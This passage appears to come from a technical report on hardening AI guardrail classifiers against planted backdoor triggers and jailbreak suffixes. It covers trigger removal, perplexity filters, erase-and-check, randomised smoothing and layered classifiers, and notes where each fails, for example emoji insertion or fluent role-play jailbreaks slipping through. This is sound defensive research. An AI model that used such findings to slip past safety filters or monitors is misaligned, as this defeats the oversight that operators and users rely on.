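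The defender can instead test a removal method by planting several kinds of trigger in copies of a clean model, running the method with the same settings, and measuring what remains. A method that fails this test is unsuitable, but one that passes could still miss a trigger built differently. The test should include models with several triggers, since an attacker may plant more than one. When Huang and colleagues planted two to four triggers together, adding a new one erased only about 36% of the originals. Training an agent to ignore one of the original triggers removed the others too in 52 of 60 cases.

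An attacker who knows the defence could also design a trigger to survive it, for instance one that changes the model's internal states in an unusual direction. Iwahana and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but didn't test it.

The removal studies used assistants, agents and general-purpose models, so they provide only indirect evidence about guardrail models. Choosing a known trigger with the same effect as the planted one should be easier for a guardrail, because it has only two verdicts. But the planted trigger might work only on one topic, such as weapons, and a repair trained on other topics could miss it.

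### Removal or retraining from a trusted checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. If someone planted the trigger after a trusted checkpoint was saved, restoring that checkpoint removes the trigger completely. The operator must then exclude the entire suspect batch of training data when retraining, or the trigger may return.

Mixing trusted weights into a poisoned model does not reliably remove its triggers. Kim and Lee tested replacing a random half of the model's weights with those of a clean model, then training the result on clean examples. Some triggers almost stopped working, but others still succeeded up to 83% of the time. Discarding all the poisoned weights avoids this problem.

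Retraining a guardrail is often practical, as Kanwat's quick repair of Shieldstral suggests, although a full training run on more data would take longer. Retraining a large assistant may take far more resources, and an operator who downloaded a finished model may have neither an earlier checkpoint nor the training data. In that case, the closest equivalent is to replace the model with one from a more trusted source.

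If the trigger entered during pretraining, every later checkpoint may contain it. Retraining on clean data may not remove it, just as safety training didn't remove the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*. Removal methods are most useful when the operator has no clean version to return to, but the operator should still be suspicious of the repaired model.

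## Running a classifier that can still be flipped

Retraining can make triggers harder to find, but a new search often still succeeds. Many operators will therefore run a classifier that a trigger can still flip. They can clean the text before the classifier scores it, run the classifier on several versions of the prompt, or add a second check that fails on different prompts. Most of these measures block more harmless text or need more computing power.

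### Cleaning the text

Text normalisation converts a prompt to a standard form before the guardrail scores it. It can delete invisible characters, replace look-alike letters with ordinary ones, and remove symbols that split words.

*SelfGrader* provides indirect evidence that normalisation matters. Inserting emoji into jailbreak prompts raised the share that got past Llama Guard from 70% to 90%, averaged over six kinds of attack. The researchers didn't test normalisation, but removing the emoji should undo much of the effect.

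The assistant should receive the same cleaned text that the guardrail scores. Otherwise, the assistant may respond to text that the guardrail hasn't checked. Where cleaning would damage code or text in some languages, the operator can score both the original and cleaned versions and use the higher score. Cleaning does nothing against a trigger made of ordinary words.

### Filtering improbable text

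Optimised triggers often look like gibberish, which a language model finds improbable. Perplexity measures this:

PPL = exp( −(1/n) Σ ln p(xₜ | earlier tokens) ).

A perplexity filter blocks any text that scores above a threshold. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) cites Alon and Kamfonas's finding that nearly 90% of GCG's strings had a perplexity above 1,000.

Because perplexity is an average, a long prompt can hide a short trigger. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −3, which gives a perplexity of 20. Adding one very unlikely token, at −12, raises the perplexity only to 22. Scoring ten tokens at a time makes the token easier to detect, because its window has a perplexity of 49, but an unusual surname could have the same effect.

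In the *SelfGrader* tests, a perplexity filter let through 62% of the GCG prompts built for Llama 3 8B, but only 4% of those built for Vicuna 13B. It flagged at most 0.6% of the harmless prompts in any test set. The comparison filter in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) causes more false alarms because its threshold is the 95th percentile of harmless text, which by definition rejects 5% of such text.

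A defender can also make optimised suffixes easier to recognise. In *Snare*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned assistants so that a search for suffixes tends to end on rare "trap" tokens, which a simple filter can detect. The filter caught 88% of the successful attacks. It wrongly flagged at most 0.4% of harmless texts on two models, but 3% to 6% on a third. The method wouldn't catch a trigger made of common words, such as a stock refusal.

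### Checking the prompt with parts removed

If a trigger hides a harmful request, removing the trigger should expose the request. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a method with a guarantee, called erase-and-check. The method runs a safety filter on the whole prompt, then on copies with the last token removed, the last two removed, and so on up to d tokens. It flags the prompt if the filter flags any version.

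To prove this, let P be a harmful prompt that the filter catches on its own, and suppose someone adds a suffix of m tokens, where m is at most d. The copy with m tokens removed is P, so the filter flags it. This holds whatever the suffix contains and however someone found it.

The guarantee covers only prompts that the filter already catches. Llama 2, used as the filter, caught 92% of 520 harmful prompts. DistilBERT, a small trained classifier, caught all 120 of its test prompts. With ShieldGemma 2B as the filter, the guarantee would cover only 28% on Kanwat's benchmark.

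The basic version also assumes that the trigger comes at the end, so it doesn't cover text placed before the request, which often succeeded in Kanwat's search. Kumar and colleagues extended the method to other positions, but the number of checks grows quickly. The table shows how many checks a 100-token prompt needs when the trigger has at most four tokens.

| Where the added tokens may be | Versions to check |
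|---|---|
| At the end | 5 |
| In one block anywhere | 395 |
| Scattered anywhere | 4,087,976 |

### The cost in false alarms

Every extra check is another chance to flag a harmless prompt. If the filter wrongly flags a share r of harmless texts and its errors are independent, erase-and-check flags a share

1 − (1 − r)^(d + 1).

With 20 erasures there are 21 checks, so a 1% false positive rate becomes 19%. A 5% rate becomes 66%.

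The measured false-alarm rate was much lower. With up to 20 erasures, the method correctly passed 97% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. Copies that differ by one token tend to get the same verdict, so their errors overlap. Kumar and colleagues also trained DistilBERT on shortened harmless prompts. But ChatGPT wrote the harmless test prompts, and real traffic may contain more borderline text.

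The method does not protect against triggers that get harmless text blocked, because it also flags a prompt if the full version looks harmful to the classifier. Some attackers may want to block other people's requests, which Kumar and colleagues overlooked when they argued that users have little reason to make their own prompts look harmful.

They also tested versions that need less computation but give no guarantee. One checked a random 30% of the shortened copies and caught more than 90% of harmful prompts with GCG suffixes of up to 20 tokens. The copy with exactly the suffix removed would be in the sample only 30% of the time, so removing part of the suffix must often have been enough. However, those suffixes targeted the plain filter, and a search against the whole procedure might find suffixes that still work when partly removed.

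An operator can reduce the harm from false alarms by sending flagged prompts to a slower, more accurate classifier instead of blocking them. The guarantee then covers only the referral to the second classifier, which can still make a mistake.

### Voting over altered copies

SmoothLLM, another method from 2023, makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, has the assistant answer every copy, and follows the majority. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) explains that this can work because changing 10% of the characters in a GCG suffix could reduce its success rate to below 1%. The same vote could use a guardrail's verdicts instead of an assistant's answers.

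If each altered copy defeats the attack with probability α, and N copies are independent, the chance that at least half do is

Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, for t from N/2 (rounded up) to N.

With ten copies, the vote succeeds 99.4% of the time when α = 0.8 but only 15% of the time when α = 0.3, which is worse than using one altered copy.

Random character changes often miss a short trigger. Suppose a 240-character prompt contains a five-character trigger, and changing any of those five characters disables it. If the defence changes 24 characters at random in each copy, it hits the trigger in only 41% of copies. A vote over ten copies succeeds about 40% of the time, so the extra copies don't help.

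SmoothLLM's original guarantee assumed that an attack always fails once at least k characters of the suffix have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) found in *Towards Realistic Guarantees* that success rates on two 7-billion-parameter models instead fell gradually as more characters changed. One curve fitted to Llama 2 levelled off at 1.3% and another at 4.3%. They replaced the assumption with a weaker one, that the attack succeeds with probability at most ε after k changes. The operator has to estimate ε from known attacks, so the new guarantee may not hold for a different kind of attack.

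Another weakness is that assistants can behave unpredictably when given garbled text. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, repair each altered copy before the assistant answers, for example by correcting the spelling or paraphrasing it. For a 95% chance of success, their bound requires each copy's reliability, α, to be at least 0.89 with ten copies or 0.69 with 40.

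In August 2026, Pratap and colleagues tested these methods on fluent jailbreak prompts, such as role-play scenarios, which have no removable trigger. Across six open assistants, the attacks succeeded on average 13.3% of the time without a defence, 15.2% with SmoothLLM and 13.2% with erase-and-check. A perplexity filter detected nothing in 3,000 runs. On one assistant, SmoothLLM raised the success rate from 24% to 38%, though this was the largest increase among 30 comparisons and may partly reflect chance. The results provide little evidence about short triggers, but they show that an operator can't rely on these methods alone.

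### SelfGrader and its adaptive test

*SelfGrader*, published in April 2026, describes a guardrail that needs only one version of the prompt. It has a language model grade the prompt from 0 to 100, once for how malicious it is and once for how harmless, using graded examples as a guide. Instead of taking the single number that the model would write, it averages over the probabilities of the possible numbers. If the average grades are m for malicious and h for harmless, the final score is

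s = 0.5m + 0.5(100 − h),

and the guardrail blocks prompts that score above 50. Suppose a prompt gets m = 80 and h = 30, for a score of 75. A trigger that lowers m to 40 but leaves h unchanged lowers the score only to 55, so the guardrail still blocks the prompt.

With Llama 3 8B as the grader, an average of 2.5% of jailbreak prompts got through across six kinds of attack. The guardrail wrongly blocked 1.9% of harmless prompts on average, and 6.3% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. It took 0.77 seconds per prompt, about as long as Llama Guard.

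The method is sensitive to how the two grades are weighted. Reducing the weight on m from 0.5 to 0.4 raised the share of handwritten jailbreak prompts that got through from 1.3% to 36.9%. With Vicuna 13B as the grader, 55% of those prompts got through even at the standard weight. An operator would have to recalibrate the method for each model.

The researchers also tested an attacker who adapts to the guardrail. They used random search to look for a suffix that made the grader more likely to write "0", then added it to the handwritten jailbreak prompts. None of these prompts got past the guardrail.

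This is weak evidence of robustness because the search had the wrong target. A zero means "completely safe" in the first grading but "extremely dangerous" in the second. If the suffix pushed both grades to zero, the score would be exactly 50, which is the threshold. A proper test would search for a suffix that lowers the combined score, preferably using gradients.

The same kind of search also didn't help against Llama Guard, so the search may be weak. In a different adaptive test, an attacking model rewrote the whole prompt in response to feedback, and 20% of attacks got past SelfGrader.

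### Why two guardrails often miss the same prompts

If two guardrails each miss 10% of harmful prompts and their errors are independent, both miss only 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. More generally, if each misses a share p and the correlation between their errors is ρ, both miss

p² + ρp(1 − p).

With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, that is 5.5%. If they always make the same mistakes, the second guardrail adds nothing.

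Two guardrails trained on the same data are likely to make correlated errors. If every refusal in that data is labeled "harmless", the same stock refusal may flip both. Models built on the same base model can also share weaknesses, even if different companies fine-tuned them.

An operator who uses two guardrails should run both on the same prompts, with and without triggers, and count how often both fail. The operator should also count false alarms, because if either guardrail can block a prompt and each wrongly flags 1% of harmless text, together they could block up to 2% of it.

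A second check that works differently from the first may help more than another similar model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared two classifiers with a linear probe that reads the protected assistant's internal activity. On about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break the safeguards, the probe's scores correlated less with the larger classifier's scores than the smaller classifier's did. Combining the larger classifier with the probe also stopped more attacks than combining it with the smaller classifier, even though all three had learned from similar data. The researchers used the test set to choose the weights for each combination, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on new attacks.

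### Anthropic's deployed classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on a guardrail system for a large commercial assistant. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version of the system, which checked prompts and answers separately. That version increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model.

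Checking answers separately from prompts could miss harmful answers written in coded language that looks innocent without the question. Cunningham and colleagues therefore introduced an "exchange classifier", which reads the prompt and answer together as the assistant writes the answer. The final system uses a probe to monitor every exchange, sends about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier, and then combines the two scores.

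People tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The table counts the attacks that got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Computing cost, first row = 100 | Serious attacks found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
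| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is a share of the older classifiers' compute, not the assistant's. If those classifiers still added about 24% to the assistant's compute, the final system would add about 0.8%.

The evidence that the final system is harder to break is weaker. If it were as easy to break as the oldest system, a difference at least this favourable would still occur by chance about 15% of the time. The 0.050% refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic that the system scored without blocking anything. The rate includes harmful requests, so it isn't a false positive rate.

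The tests didn't measure short triggers separately. An operator concerned about triggers could keep an additional classifier that reads only the assistant's answer. A trigger in the prompt could reach that classifier only if the assistant repeated it.

### What to log and when to retest

For each decision, the operator should record the log-odds from every layer, the threshold, and the versions of the model, instructions and normalisation software. The operator should also keep the text from before and after normalisation where privacy rules allow.

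Erase-and-check is also useful on logged prompts, where a false alarm takes up a reviewer's time but doesn't block a user. If a prompt's log-odds rise from −3 to +4 when its last two tokens are removed, reviewers should look more closely at those tokens. They should also examine prompts on which the layers give very different results.

Reviewers can find the classifier's misses only in the traffic it passed, so they need a random sample of that traffic. If one passed prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of containing at least one harmful prompt.

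The operator should repeat the flip tests after any change to the guardrail, its instructions, the threshold or the normalisation rules. A probe also needs retesting whenever the assistant changes, because it reads the assistant's internal activity. Changes to the software that runs a model can also make retesting necessary, as Kumarappan and Mehrotra cite evidence that compressing a model's temporary memory can silently damage its safety training.

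Between these changes, the operator can run a small daily test on a fixed set of harmful and harmless prompts, with and without known triggers. This test can detect only the triggers it contains. Searching for new ones takes more work, but the operator should do it on a regular schedule and whenever reviewers find an unexplained flip.
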